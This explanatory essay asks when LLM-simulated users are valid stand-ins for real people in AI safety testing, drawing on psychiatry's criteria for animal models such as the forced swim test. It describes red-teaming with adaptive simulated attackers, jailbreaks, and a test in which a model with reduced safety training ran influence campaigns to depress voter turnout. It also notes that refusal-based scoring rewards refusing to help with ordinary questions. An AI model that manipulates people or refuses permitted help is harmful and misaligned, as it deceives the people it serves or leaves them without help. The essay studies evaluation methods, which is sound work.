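# When simulated users are valid stand-ins for real people in AI safety testing

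## What are simulated users, and why are they used in safety testing?

A simulated user is a language model that a tester has instructed to play a person talking to an AI system. A language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict which words come next, so it can continue a piece of writing, such as a conversation. Developers make products like ChatGPT and Claude by training such a model further to act as a helpful assistant.

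A language model can write either the user's or the assistant's side of a conversation. Given a description of a tired nurse or an angry customer, it writes the messages such a person might send, and a second language model, the assistant being tested, answers them. Developers now use these conversations to check, before release, whether a product gives dangerous advice, helps criminals or treats people in distress badly.

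### One test, step by step

In an invented example, a tester wants to know whether an assistant gives in when people press it for medical reassurance. The tester writes a persona, a description of the person to be played. The persona is Ruth, who is 61, takes tablets for high blood pressure, felt dizzy last week, and wants somebody to tell her she can stop taking them. The tester puts this persona into the simulator, which is the language model together with its prompt and settings. The simulator then writes Ruth's opening message, in which she asks whether people ever come off these tablets.

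The tested assistant receives that message as it would a customer's, and answers that some people do, with a doctor's supervision. Software passes the answer back to the simulator, which uses the persona and the conversation so far to write Ruth's next message. She says that the surgery never picks up the phone, and that surely one week off can't hurt. The assistant replies that a week is probably fine. After two more exchanges, the software stops at its preset limit of four messages from Ruth. A judge model, which is another language model with a written marking scheme, reads the transcript and fails it because of the second reply. The tester then repeats this process with several hundred personas and reports the share of conversations that failed.

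Published tests follow this outline but differ in the details. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tests AI companions, which are chatbots that play a friend or partner. Its simulator receives the persona, the scenario, the category of harm being tested and an instruction to apply pressure. The tested assistant gets no hint that it is being tested. The procedure generates 1,300 conversations at each of four lengths (one, three, five and seven turns). The judge model labels each conversation safe or unsafe and quotes any unsafe replies. Comparing the share of unsafe conversations at each length shows whether longer conversations carry more risk.

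The simplest way to end a simulated conversation is to set a fixed limit on its length, but real people leave when they have what they wanted. One simulator, ChatBench, therefore learns when to end the conversation as well as how to ask the first question and follow-ups, according to *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026).

The judge model is another source of error because its verdicts vary with the wording of its instructions and from one run to the next. *TurnFlow* (2026) tries to limit this variation by using the language model only to pick out evidence from the conversation, then applying fixed rules to reach a verdict.

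The method of aggregation can change a score a great deal. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a new model), the score is the share of conversations in which the assistant behaved appropriately from beginning to end. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the score for simulated mental-health conversations is the share of individual assistant messages that comply with policy. If an assistant gets each reply right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it scores 95% by message but only about 60% (0.95 to the tenth power) by conversation when each conversation has ten replies. Replies within one conversation are not really independent, so the true gap will differ, but the two companies' percentages still aren't directly comparable.

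### Ordinary, vulnerable and hostile users

Some simulators play ordinary users, who have a task and no particular weakness or ill intent. In τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark, a language model plays an airline or retail customer, and the benchmark tests whether the chatbot follows the company's rules while handling the request.

Vulnerable users are people whom a bad reply could hurt more than it would hurt most people, because of illness, age or circumstances. *SimAI* (2026) simulates 42 of them in long conversations with three commercial models (GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) to see how each model responds as a person's delusions develop.

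Hostile users want the assistant to do something harmful, usually to somebody else. The simulated attackers in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) probe the assistant, read its refusals and change tactics over several turns. In a set of tests on covert political influence, Anthropic's simulated users make requests that look like routine editing or debugging and gradually reveal their deceptive purpose.

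One persona can combine these roles. A person in crisis may push a model as hard as an attacker would, and OpenAI describes its simulated users for mental-health testing as "realistic, yet adversarial".

The purpose of the test matters as much as the persona. Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make an AI system behave harmfully. A single bad transcript counts as a finding because the assistant produced the harmful reply and may do so again for anyone who sends similar messages. OpenAI scores its hostile conversations similarly. If the attacker gets *n* attempts, the assistant passes only by resisting all *n*.

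Product evaluation measures how well an assistant serves the people who will use it, and how often it fails them. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) scores customer-service agents on criteria such as whether they understood the request, followed the procedure and closed the task. Such a failure rate means little unless the simulated customers resemble real ones in what they ask and how they ask it.

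Confusing the two purposes leads to large mistakes about how common a harm is. In OpenAI's adversarial simulations, 18% of GPT-5.5's mental-health replies broke policy, against about 1% for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimated the rates in real ChatGPT conversations at roughly 0.03% of replies for GPT-5.5 and 0.02% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model did better by both methods, but GPT-5.5's simulated rate was some 600 times the estimate from real traffic. A large gap is expected because OpenAI built the simulations around hard cases, and it warns that their error rates do not represent average use.

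### Why testers do without people

The easiest way to test an assistant is with a fixed list of questions, and for a long time this was the usual method. But a fixed list leaves out how the user reacts. *KnowSim* (2026) points out that in a conversation, each reply from the assistant shapes what the user says next, and so also affects the final verdict. Ruth's second message, which drew the bad advice, made sense only as an answer to the assistant's first.

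Replaying old conversations from real customers has the same problem. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* gives an example from business use, in which a recorded "yes" or "that one" makes no sense when the new assistant asks a different question from the old one. OpenAI avoids this by taking a real ChatGPT conversation and regenerating only the final reply with the new model. When OpenAI tried the method on a model already in service, the estimated rates of policy violations were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real ones. That is good accuracy, and the users are real, but the method generates only one new reply, so it cannot show how the conversation would have continued.

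People can react, and testers can hire them to play users, but human role-play is slow and expensive, and two people will play the same part differently. Vulnerable users have to be played by experts, so even fewer people are available. *SimAI*, for example, adopts an evaluation framework from work in which psychologists played the patients.

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares simulation with two ways of studying real users, controlled trials and field studies of everyday use. Trials randomly assign people to different versions of the assistant, so they can show that the assistant caused a change, but participants drop out over the weeks and may behave differently when they know that researchers are logging their conversations. Field studies capture natural behaviour but cannot separate the assistant's influence from everything else in a person's life,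 and AI companies hold most of the data.

The ethical reason for using simulated users is strongest when the possible harm is most severe. For example, testers could directly compare how much two versions of an assistant feed delusions by assigning people prone to delusions to the version they suspect is worse, but no ethics board should allow that experiment. With a simulated user, testers can let the conversation go badly without exposing a real person to harm.

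Simulation also makes it easier to compare versions of an assistant. A tester can run the same persona against last month's version and this month's a hundred times each, whereas a real person would remember the first conversation during the second. The persona and procedure stay the same across runs, though the simulator's wording varies and its messages depend on the replies it gets.

Mitchell and colleagues add that simulations can explore risks not yet visible in real use, but they also say that a simulator cannot reveal risks absent from its training data. These claims are somewhat in tension. Both can be true if simulation is good for testing a product nobody has used yet for known kinds of harm, but poor at discovering kinds of harm nobody has described.

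### From booking systems to safety tests

Simulated users are much older than ChatGPT. In the 1990s, researchers had too few recorded conversations to train spoken dialogue systems, so some built statistical models of the user. *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2015) traces these models back to 1997. The early ones predicted the user's next move, such as naming a destination, from the moves just before it. In 2009, Schatzmann and Young introduced a more structured simulator, which drew a random goal hidden from the dialogue system and kept an agenda, a stack of things the user still had to say. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) kept the agenda and added a neural network to turn each move into a sentence. Later simulators used large language models to write all of the user's messages, and *Simulating User Diversity in Task-Oriented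 Dialogue Systems using Large Language Models* (2025) gives the models detailed user profiles to write from. Meanwhile, social scientists had begun giving survey questions to language models told to answer as people of a given age, sex or political leaning. Critics found flaws in that practice, and *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* cites their findings as a reason for caution when testing chatbots with simulated users.

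Early simulators mostly booked flights and restaurant tables, where a poor imitation of the customer did little harm. Today, developers also use simulated users to help decide what to release. In the multi-turn tests that Anthropic described in September 2026, its policy experts write each simulated user's persona, aims and tactics, and an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes the messages. Each area of risk has its own marking scheme. On child safety, the new model behaved appropriately in 84% of conversations without the consumer product's standing instructions and in 100% with them. Anthropic also changed those instructions before launch, after its experts found weaknesses in how the model talked about self-harm. Outside researchers can run their own simulations with Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for auditing models in simulated multi-turn settings.

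### From a conversation with a model to a claim about people

Ruth's transcript shows only that the assistant, given those messages, wrote that a week without the tablets was probably fine. A developer who acts on this result also believes that real patients would press the assistant in a similar way and get a similar reply, and that some of them would then stop taking their tablets. No patients took part in the test, so the evidence for those beliefs has to come from elsewhere.

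Anthropic encountered this problem in a test of political manipulation. A version of its model with reduced safety training ran influence campaigns lasting several simulated weeks, including one meant to depress turnout for a candidate, and scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in the two scenarios. Anthropic associates scores in that range with its upper threshold for harmful manipulation, but it called the result inconclusive. The scores were close to the test's maximum, and the campaigns targeted simulated users, whereas the threshold depends partly on whether a person comes to trust the model and whether a changed belief lasts.

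A perfect score with simulated users does not prove that a model is safe for real ones, for the same reason that success against simulated targets does not prove that it can manipulate people. *SimAI* likewise treats its findings as evidence about how assistants respond to simulated vulnerable users and leaves open whether the findings carry over to real conversations.

Engineers of dialogue systems knew that simulated users differ from real people long before safety testers faced the same problem. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) already called this gap the major limitation of training systems on simulated users. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* advises validating the simulated user first, as one would any measuring instrument, and only then using its conversations to judge an assistant. Deciding what that validation should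 involve is harder, because a simulated patient could sound exactly like a worried real one and still give in, or hold out, where no real patient would.

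## How does psychiatry decide whether an animal is a valid model?

Psychiatry ran into the same difficulty with animals. Researchers are not allowed to make people severely depressed to study depression, so they induce something like it in rats, mice or monkeys and test drugs and theories on them. The animal and the procedure together are called an animal model. However, a rat cannot tell anyone that it has lost hope, and it may sit still for unrelated reasons. Since the 1960s, researchers have argued about what evidence they need before drawing conclusions about patients from an animal model.

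### How the criteria arose

Early standards for animal tests were mostly about convenience. In 1964 Janssen proposed eight standards for tests of new drugs, including speed, simplicity and reproducibility. Belzung and Lemoine (2011) point out in *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders* that none of the eight referred to patients. In 1969 McKinney and Bunney published the first explicit criteria for when an animal's condition can stand for a human one.

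Much of their evidence came from monkeys. *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* (van den Berg, 2022) describes an experiment in which Harry Harlow's group took four infant rhesus monkeys from their mothers for three weeks. The infants screeched, cried and ran about, then grew inactive. The psychoanalyst John Bowlby had seen the same sequence, protest and then despair, in young children hospitalized without their mothers. The children then went through a third stage, detachment, in which they showed little sign of attachment when their mothers visited, but the monkeys clung to their mothers more after the separation than before it.

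McKinney and Bunney compared outward signs of depression, such as withdrawal, slowed movement and weight loss, rather than feelings, and they set five requirements. The animal's symptoms should be reasonably like a patient's, researchers should be able to observe and measure them, and different observers should agree on what they see. Treatments that reverse depression in people should reverse the animal's condition, and other researchers should be able to reproduce it. Belzung and Lemoine found that the list does not require the same cause or the same biochemistry, although later papers often credit McKinney and Bunney with requiring both. A monkey could therefore meet all five requirements and still be inactive for a different reason from the patient. Abramson and Seligman added similarity of cause in 1977.

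Most researchers now use the scheme in Willner's *The validity of animal models of depression* (1984), which reviews 18 models against three standards. Face validity is how closely the animal's condition resembles the patient's. Construct validity is how far the animal's behavior has the same causes as the patient's. Willner took this term from psychological testing, where Cronbach and Meehl had proposed it in 1955. Predictive validity is how well results in the animal predict results in people.

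Willner defined predictive validity narrowly, in terms of drugs, and set four tests for it:

1. Antidepressants that act in different ways all reverse the animal's condition.
2. There are no misses, meaning drugs that help patients but do nothing for the animal.
3. There are no false alarms, meaning drugs that work in the animal but are useless to patients.
4. The drugs that are more potent in patients are also more potent in the animal.

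Other researchers count any correct prediction about people as evidence of predictive validity, whether or not it concerns a treatment. Only this wider sense can be used when there are no drugs to compare.

Willner could assess five of the 18 models for predictive validity only, seven for predictive and face validity, and six potentially for all three kinds. A model that could be assessed for all three could still do badly on them. For the other 12, Willner could not assess whether animal and patient shared a cause or mechanism. Willner rejected two traditional models as invalid, one of which tests whether a drug undoes the effects of reserpine and the other whether it strengthens those of amphetamine. The four best models were chronic stress, learned helplessness and electrical self-stimulation of the brain, all in rats, and the separation of young monkeys from their mothers.

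Learned helplessness shows how the grading works. An animal given electric shocks it could not escape will later fail to escape shocks it could. According to van den Berg, Willner noted that various antidepressants reversed this passivity. Drugs known to be useless against depression did not reverse it, although researchers had not tested every drug likely to give a false positive. The antidepressants differed too little in strength for researchers to apply the potency test. The model's face validity was more mixed. Helpless animals share many symptoms with depressed patients, but helplessness also accompanies other psychiatric disorders, and it was unclear which group of depressed patients the animals resembled.

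The construct validity of the separated-monkey model was uncertain. Infant monkeys and infant children suffer the same loss and react in similar ways, so the cause is probably the same. But researchers disagreed about how this infant depression relates to adult depression, and even about whether losing a loved one is a significant cause of depression in adults. The monkeys may therefore be a good model of infant depression but a poor model of adult depression, which is the condition most people want to treat.

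### Five criteria instead of three

Researchers came to use the term "construct validity" too broadly. Some claimed it for an animal model because the early cause matched that of the human disorder, others because the biology did, and most looked at only one of these. Belzung and Lemoine separated them and arrived at five criteria.

| Criterion | What has to match | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Homological validity | The species and strain suit the question | A nematode worm is a poor choice for studying shrinkage of the hippocampus in depression, but a better one for basic responses of the serotonin system to stress |
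| Pathogenic validity | The early experiences and later triggers that lead to illness | Taking rat pups from their mothers for three hours a day in their first two weeks stands for early loss of parental care |
| Mechanistic validity | The mental or biological process that produces the symptoms | Helpless animals show a bias in their thinking like that of depressed patients |
| Face validity | Behaviour and bodily signs | A rodent's nest-building stands for a person's daily activity, and its stress hormone corticosterone for human cortisol |
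| Predictive validity | The effect of triggers and treatments on those signs | Chronic stress brings on signs of depression in both species, and long-term antidepressants relieve them in both |

A trigger has to mean the same thing to the animal as it does to the person, but it can be physically different. An experimenter can therefore frighten a rat with a cat to study the fear a person feels on meeting a bear.

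The scheme's most useful distinction is between mechanism and prediction, because a model can have one without the other. Removing a rat's olfactory bulbs, which process smell, causes changes elsewhere in its brain close to those in depressed patients. But losing the sense of smell does not make people depressed, so the model has some of the right mechanism but the wrong trigger. Conversely, caffeine or lactate can bring on panic attacks, and an experimenter can reproduce that link in an animal while knowing little about the biology behind it.

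### Two explanations for a helpless animal

Learned helplessness had one of the highest ratings in Willner's review, and for decades researchers probably had the wrong explanation for it.

Seligman and Maier, who did the original experiments on dogs, thought the dogs had learned that nothing they did affected the shocks, and so had stopped trying. A rival theory is that passivity is an animal's automatic response to prolonged shock, and that an animal that can end the shocks learns to suppress this response. Both theories predict that animals without control will later sit still and that animals with control will later escape, so researchers could not tell from the animals' behaviour which theory was right, however often they repeated the shock experiments.

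Before setting out its own criteria for machines, *When can an AI agent serve as a model of human psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes how an intervention on the brain could distinguish between two explanations of helplessness. Amat and colleagues silenced a region of rats' prefrontal cortex while the rats could end shocks by turning a wheel. If helplessness comes from learning that action is useless, these rats should have been fine afterwards, because their actions had worked. If passivity is automatic and an animal with control uses that region to suppress it, the rats should have become passive. The rats still learned to end the shocks, but a day later, in a new escape task, they were as passive as rats that had never had control. From this result and later studies of the same circuit, Maier and Seligman concluded that passivity is the default.

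The drug results had not revealed this, since antidepressants reverse the passivity whichever theory is true. The difference could matter a good deal to patients, because a therapist who followed the old theory would try to undo a false belief, while the new one suggests giving people repeated experience of control. But the experiment settles the question only for rats, and finding out whether depressed people are passive for the same reason requires evidence from people.

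### The forced swim test

The best-known dispute over validity concerns the forced swim test, in which researchers put a rat in a cylinder of water too deep for it to stand in, with no way to climb out. *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety* describes the usual version for rats, in which the animal spends 15 minutes in the water on the first day and five minutes on the next. Observers time how long it floats without struggling. Roger Porsolt and colleagues introduced the test in 1977, after finding that rats on antidepressants float less, and called the floating "behavioural despair".

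Hawkins and colleagues soon objected. They accepted the test as a way to find drugs but thought the rats were floating to save energy. On the second day the rats went back to floating almost at once and defecated less, a sign of less fear, as if they had learned that somebody would take them out. Porsolt still saw lowered mood in the floating but conceded that the procedure was "not a model for depression in the rat", according to *Coping with the Forced Swim Stressor*. But some 20 years later researchers were promoting it as a model of depression, and by 2018 most papers called the floating depression-like, despair or helplessness without comment, as Molendijk and de Kloet report in *Forced swim stressor*.

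The argument for treating the test as a model of depression was largely circular. Some drugs that helped some depressed patients also made rats float less, so researchers took floating as a sign of depression and then looked for new antidepressants among the drugs that reduced floating. *Encore*, a review of behavioural models of stress and mood disorders, adds that the original drugs had only limited effectiveness.

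Validating a test this way favours more drugs of the same kind. The established antidepressants that work in the swim test typically act on serotonin or noradrenaline, two of the brain's chemical messengers. A drug that relieves depression in another way might leave the rat floating. The company would then drop it before any patient took it, so nobody would discover the mistake. *Advice on use of the forced swim test* (2023), from the UK's Animals in Science Committee, calls the procedure a "black-box test" because nobody knows why it works when it does. The committee therefore thinks researchers have to keep checking it against patients' results as new kinds of drug appear.

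False alarms are easier to find. NC3Rs' *Position paper* (2024), from the British centre that promotes alternatives to animal experiments, lists some antipsychotics and anti-anxiety drugs that reduce floating even though doctors don't use them as antidepressants. Stimulants reduce it too, perhaps only because they make a rat move more. But stimulants have lifted the mood of some elderly and dying patients, so this result may not be a false alarm.

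A floating rat also looks as though it has given up, which makes the test persuasive. *A paradigm shift in translational psychiatry through rodent neuroethology* warns that short tests of this type may show only a "phenocopy", the same behaviour without the same cause. Experts disagree about how closely the behaviour resembles depression. Belzung and Lemoine gave the test moderate marks because it reproduces one symptom, resignation, while NC3Rs says it has no face validity. The disagreement comes from how the floating is explained. It resembles depression if the rat has given up, but not if the rat is saving energy, so a judgement of resemblance can already contain a guess about the mechanism.

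The same mistake occurs with other conditions. *Logical fallacies in animal model research* (Sjoberg, 2017) discusses a strain of rat used to study attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The rats are overactive and impulsive, and like many children with ADHD they prefer a small reward now to a larger one later. Studies suggest that the children choose this way to shorten the total wait, and some researchers concluded that the rats were also unwilling to wait. But an experimenter can explain the timing of a task to a child and not to a rat, and the rats may be reacting to the size or immediacy of the reward. The experiments therefore do not show that the rats and the children make the same choice for the same reason.

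Researchers can tell whether a model predicts anything about a new drug only after people have taken the drug. *Encore* reports that of 109 compounds big drug companies put through the swim test, 31 reached studies in people, only seven had antidepressant effects there, and none won approval. These figures are discouraging, but they do not give the test's accuracy. To calculate that, researchers would need the swim-test result for each compound and human trials of the other 78, including any that had failed in rats.

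Athéa and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms*, find the same limit across biology. How closely two species are related gives a reasonable but unreliable first guess at how far a result will carry over from one to the other. For example, the machinery cells use to release chemicals is very similar in single-celled organisms and human nerve endings, yet mice and people differ in key proteins at the junctions between nerve cells. Athéa and Heck conclude that researchers can make a better estimate afterwards, by comparing results from several species. This is sensible advice for biologists who can wait, but less helpful to somebody who has to decide now whether a drug is worth giving to patients.

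### Where the swim test stands now

Official opinion has turned against the swim test as a model of depression but is divided on its use for finding drugs. NC3Rs calls its use as a model "indefensible". The Animals in Science Committee advised the British government not to allow the test as a model of depression or for studies of anxiety, but thought it might still be justifiable for screening possible antidepressants and for research on stress. The government accepted the advice in March 2024. In a written answer to Parliament, *Animal Experiments*, the minister Hanson (2025) said that only three British licences still authorised the test and that all three would expire by 2028.

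Australia has gone further. Its medical research council (NHMRC, 2023) barred new projects it funds from using the forced swim test to model depression, and demands robust evidence of validity for any other purpose. The state of New South Wales banned the test with its *Animal Research Amendment* Act (2024). The Physicians Committee, a campaign group, reports in *Congress Urges NIH on Forced Swim Tests and Cephalopod Oversight* (2026) that the US Congress has urged the National Institutes of Health to stop funding the test. AbbVie and Pfizer have stopped using it, and drug regulators do not require it. Yet it remains one of the most widely used tests in depression research, according to *Mapping the evolution of the forced swim test* by Brandwein, Leenaars and colleagues (2026).

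One reason is that nobody has validated an animal-free replacement. Among the animal tests, NC3Rs sees promise in one that measures how an animal interprets ambiguous signals. A rat learns that a high tone brings a reward and a low tone brings something bad, and then hears tones in between. A rat that treats most of these as signs of something bad shows a negative bias, which researchers can measure in a similar way in depressed people. The test responds to both traditional antidepressants and ketamine, a fast-acting drug that works differently, and its results distinguish between them. It models one component of depression, and van den Berg describes a general move since the 1990s toward models of this kind and away from animals that were supposed to have the whole disorder.

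### The case for animal models

Defenders of the swim test reply that a company can use it to sort drugs whether or not the rat is depressed, as long as every drug that helps patients changes how long a rat floats. The Animals in Science Committee sets out and largely accepts this argument. It also notes that companies abandon promising drugs for many reasons, so a compound that never reached the market is not necessarily a false positive.

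Critics also point out that rats respond to drugs within a day while most patients wait weeks to feel better. NC3Rs partly answers this objection by noting that a single dose of some antidepressants changes how people process emotional information, even if they are healthy volunteers. A quick test on healthy rats could therefore be detecting a real early effect of the drug.

These are good replies for drugs that resemble existing antidepressants. Several reviews confirm that such drugs reduce floating, though *Evidence-based severity assessment of the forced swim test in the rat* cautions that studies with negative results often go unpublished. The replies are much weaker for drugs that work in a new way, which psychiatry needs most. The committee itself says it cannot be certain the test would detect those.

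Athéa and Heck defend animal models more broadly. They argue that a model can only be valid for a particular purpose, so a mouse that is useless for studying despair may be excellent for studying one gene. They add that a living animal has an advantage over a computer model, which contains only what its builders put in and may leave out something crucial that nobody knew about. An animal has all its biology, including the parts that no theory mentions yet, and later experiments can uncover them. For example, researchers spent decades explaining learned helplessness in rats without the prefrontal circuit behind it, but the circuit was there to be found.

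## What do those criteria demand of a simulated user?

Willner's three standards carry over to simulated users if a change to the assistant takes the place of the drug. The change could be a new model version, a rewritten set of standing instructions or a filter that blocks some replies. A tester runs the changed assistant on simulated users to learn whether it would treat real users better, much as a psychiatrist gives a rat a drug to learn whether it would help patients. The table applies the standards to Ruth, the simulated patient who wants to stop taking her blood-pressure tablets.

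| Criterion | What it demands | Ruth meets it if | Ruth fails it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face validity | The simulated user talks and acts like the people it stands for | Her messages are as vague and worried as real patients' messages, and she leaves when they would | She writes tidy paragraphs and gives her exact dose at once |
| Construct validity | It reacts for the same reasons | She accepts a reassuring reply because it is what she hoped to hear | She accepts any reply, because the model that plays her tends to agree with whatever it reads |
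| Predictive validity | It gives the same verdict on assistants, and on changes to them, as real users do | The new version misleads fewer simulated patients and fewer real ones | The new version misleads fewer simulated patients and just as many real ones |

Belzung and Lemoine's finer criteria for animal models also have counterparts for simulated users. Choosing a species corresponds to choosing the language model that plays the user, and a model heavily trained to be polite is a poor choice for playing an abusive customer. Their rule that a trigger must mean the same thing to the animal as to the person is harder to satisfy. A lonely person loses something when a companion chatbot ends a friendship, but there is no good reason to think a simulator does, even if it can write a desperate reply.

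Willner's four tests of predictive validity apply to simulated users with little change. Safety measures of several different kinds that protect real users should all protect simulated ones. Simulated tests should not miss a measure that works for real users or show a benefit from one that doesn't, and the measures that help real users most should also help simulated users most. To check any of this, testers need a way to measure how far results from simulated users differ from those of real users.

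### Levels and effects

Suppose patients like Ruth talk to two versions of an assistant, A and B, and some come away believing they can safely stop their tablets. Let R(A) be the share of real patients whom version A misleads in this way, and S(A) the share of simulated patients, with R(B) and S(B) defined likewise for version B. Each share is a level, and the level error for version A is S(A) − R(A).

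The effect of switching from A to B is R(B) − R(A) among real patients and S(B) − S(A) among simulated ones. The effect error is the simulated effect minus the real effect, and its terms can be rearranged:

[S(B) − S(A)] − [R(B) − R(A)] = [S(B) − R(B)] − [S(A) − R(A)]

The right-hand side is the level error for B minus the level error for A. If the simulator is wrong by the same amount for both versions, the two errors cancel, however large they are. Here are two invented simulators:

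| | Misled by A | Misled by B | Effect of switching to B | Effect error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real patients | 12% | 8% | −4 points | |
| Simulator X | 32% | 28% | −4 points | 0 |
| Simulator Y | 11% | 13% | +2 points | +6 points |

Simulator X is the right one for choosing between the versions, even though it makes patients far too gullible and its 32% would be badly wrong as a forecast. Simulator Y's estimates are always within five percentage points of the real figures, but a developer who relied on them would keep the worse assistant.

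A small average error doesn't guarantee that comparisons between groups are accurate either. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a case in which a model's answers are slightly too high for one group and too low by the same amount for the other. The errors average zero, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by twice that amount.

A bias can also multiply every rate by the same factor. Tripling rates of 12% and 8%, for example, gives 36% and 24%, which preserves the ratio between the versions but triples the difference. OpenAI's mental-health figures fit neither pattern. The simulation correctly showed GPT-5.6 Sol breaking policy less often than GPT-5.5, but it exaggerated both the difference and the ratio between them, perhaps because the older model had the most room to improve on hard cases.

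*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured how much error cancels, using survey answers rather than conversations. Six language models answered 60 opinion questions as if they were people from 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared their answers with real surveys. About 58% of the variance in the errors was common to all six models, and 65% of that shared part was the same in every country, so comparing two countries removed it. The average error still fell only from about 20 percentage points for a single country to 17 for the difference between two, because errors that varied by country remained and a difference includes those errors from both countries. Zerhoudi adds that researchers still need to test whether a simulator's bias in conversations is similar from one system to another.

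A simulated user may not stay the same person when the assistant changes. A persona leaves most of a person's life unstated, and the simulator fills the gaps based on the conversation so far, including the assistant's replies. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call the result user drift. In their illustration, a 30-year-old man meets a health coach who talks in technical terms, and the simulator starts to write him as a serious athlete. With a coach who speaks more generally, the same persona becomes a less active man, so the tester is comparing two different users as well as two coaches.

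To test for drift, the researchers had an assistant either praise or criticise a book or film over several turns. They then asked the simulated users about things the conversation could not have changed, such as their race, citizenship and political party. With most of the models, the answers depended on which conversation the simulated user had been given. Adding task-relevant details to the persona often reduced the drift, and the estimated effect of the conversation shifted with the first details added, then settled. But in their survey experiment, adding general facts such as income and education made drift worse for several models, so a longer description of Ruth won't always reduce drift. A tester could easily check for it by asking Ruth her age and former job after each conversation and comparing her answers across the two versions of the assistant.

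### Rankings, misses and false alarms

With more than two assistants, a tester can check whether simulated and real users rank them in the same order. A common measure of this agreement is Kendall's tau. It is the share of all pairs of assistants on which the two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree, so it runs from −1 to 1.

*AutoSim* (2026) compares a simulated user's ranking of 14 search systems with the official ranking by NIST, the American standards institute, and reports a tau of 0.65. If there are no ties, the two rankings agree on a little over four pairs in five. Among the six systems closest in quality, tau was 0.33 in the 2023 data (10 of 15 pairs in the right order) and 0.87 in the 2024 data (14 of 15). Developers mostly have to choose between versions of similar quality, so a good tau over a wide range of systems is weak evidence that a simulated user can rank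 those versions correctly. Tau also ignores the size of differences, so a slightly safer version counts the same as a much safer one.

Some decisions need only a yes or no, such as whether a change to an assistant makes it more harmful. A simulation can err by missing a harmful change or by raising a false alarm about a harmless one. Sensitivity is the share of harmful changes that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless changes that it doesn't flag.

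Suppose that 20 of 100 changes harm real users, and the simulation flags 16 of them and eight of the 80 harmless ones. Its sensitivity is 80%, its specificity is 90%, and two-thirds of its alarms are correct. If only 20 in 1,000 changes are harmful, the same sensitivity and specificity produce 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only about one alarm in seven is correct. A developer may accept that rate when a false alarm wastes a day's work and a missed harmful change reaches millions of people, but the engineers may also learn to ignore the alarms.

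Willner's terms can be confusing here because van den Berg describes them as errors about treatments, while safety testers care about harms. If a safety fix works on simulated users but fails on real ones, Willner would count a false positive, but in terms of harm it is a miss, because real users are still harmed and the simulation no longer shows it.

Realism is a poor substitute for any of these measures. In *SimEval-IR*, Zerhoudi (2026) examined a standard realism test, which measures how well a classifier can distinguish simulated search sessions from real ones. Simulators' scores on this test had almost no correlation (0.09) with how validly they ranked search systems. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) reports a similar gap in social-science experiments, where a model did not reliably estimate treatment effects best in the countries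 whose answers it imitated best.

### What a test can claim

How much of this a tester has to establish depends on the claim. Lin (2025) argues in *From Prompts to Constructs* that, in psychological research with language models, basic accuracy checks may be enough when a model is used to sort text, but a claim that it simulates anxiety needs far more evidence.

The claim "the assistant can say this" requires the least of a simulated user. One transcript is enough if the reply is harmful and the tester can reproduce it. Ruth doesn't have to resemble a typical patient, but her messages must be ones a real person could send.

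To support a claim about a level, such as "It does this in 5% of conversations with users", a test needs the right mix of simulated users, sending the messages real people would send. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists three conditions for inferring behaviour in use from behaviour in a test: the sample has to be large enough, the inputs have to represent those in real use, and good performance has to extend beyond the particular inputs tested. Running more conversations helps only with the first condition. If all the simulated patients are too polite, even a million of them will produce a precise but wrong estimate. Such errors occur even in routine customer service, where *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers were too cooperative and made assistants look more successful than they were with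 people.

"Version B is safer than version A" is a claim about an effect. It can be correct despite a large error in levels, as Simulator X shows, but it is unreliable if the bias changes between versions. The two scores also have to measure the same thing, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) finds that published comparisons of attack success often fail to ensure this. The paper's parallel is a medical trial that compares three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one, a flaw that no sample size would fix. A similar problem arises when an attacker gets many attempts at one assistant and a single attempt at another.

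Chouldechova and colleagues also distinguish what a study measures from the claim that one version is "safer". Most studies of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round an assistant's safety training) count a refusal as safe. By that standard, a version that refused to discuss tablets would score better than one that gave Ruth sound advice, even if it left real patients to guess. A comparison can therefore be statistically sound without showing which version is safer.

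The claim that users are harmed needs evidence from real people. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) quotes Ibrahim and colleagues, who wrote that evaluations "cannot measure [the model's] impact on human perception and behavior". If the simulated user Ruth writes that she has thrown her tablets away, no real person's blood pressure rises. For such cases, Kaur borrows medicine's rule that a substitute measure supports a claim about the outcome of interest only if it predicts that outcome in the population concerned.

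Separate studies may not support a claim about harm when combined, even if each is sound. For example, one study might show that an assistant often gives bad advice to simulated pensioners, and another that bad advice led real students to skip their medicine. Together they would not establish how many pensioners stop taking their medicine. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) proposes checking whether the people, system, outcome or conditions change from one study to the next.

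### What red-teaming can and cannot establish

Red-teaming by itself usually supports only the claim that an assistant can give a harmful reply, but that is often enough to act on. If an assistant gives a simulated teenager instructions for self-harm even once, the developer does not need to know how typical the teenager was before fixing the assistant.

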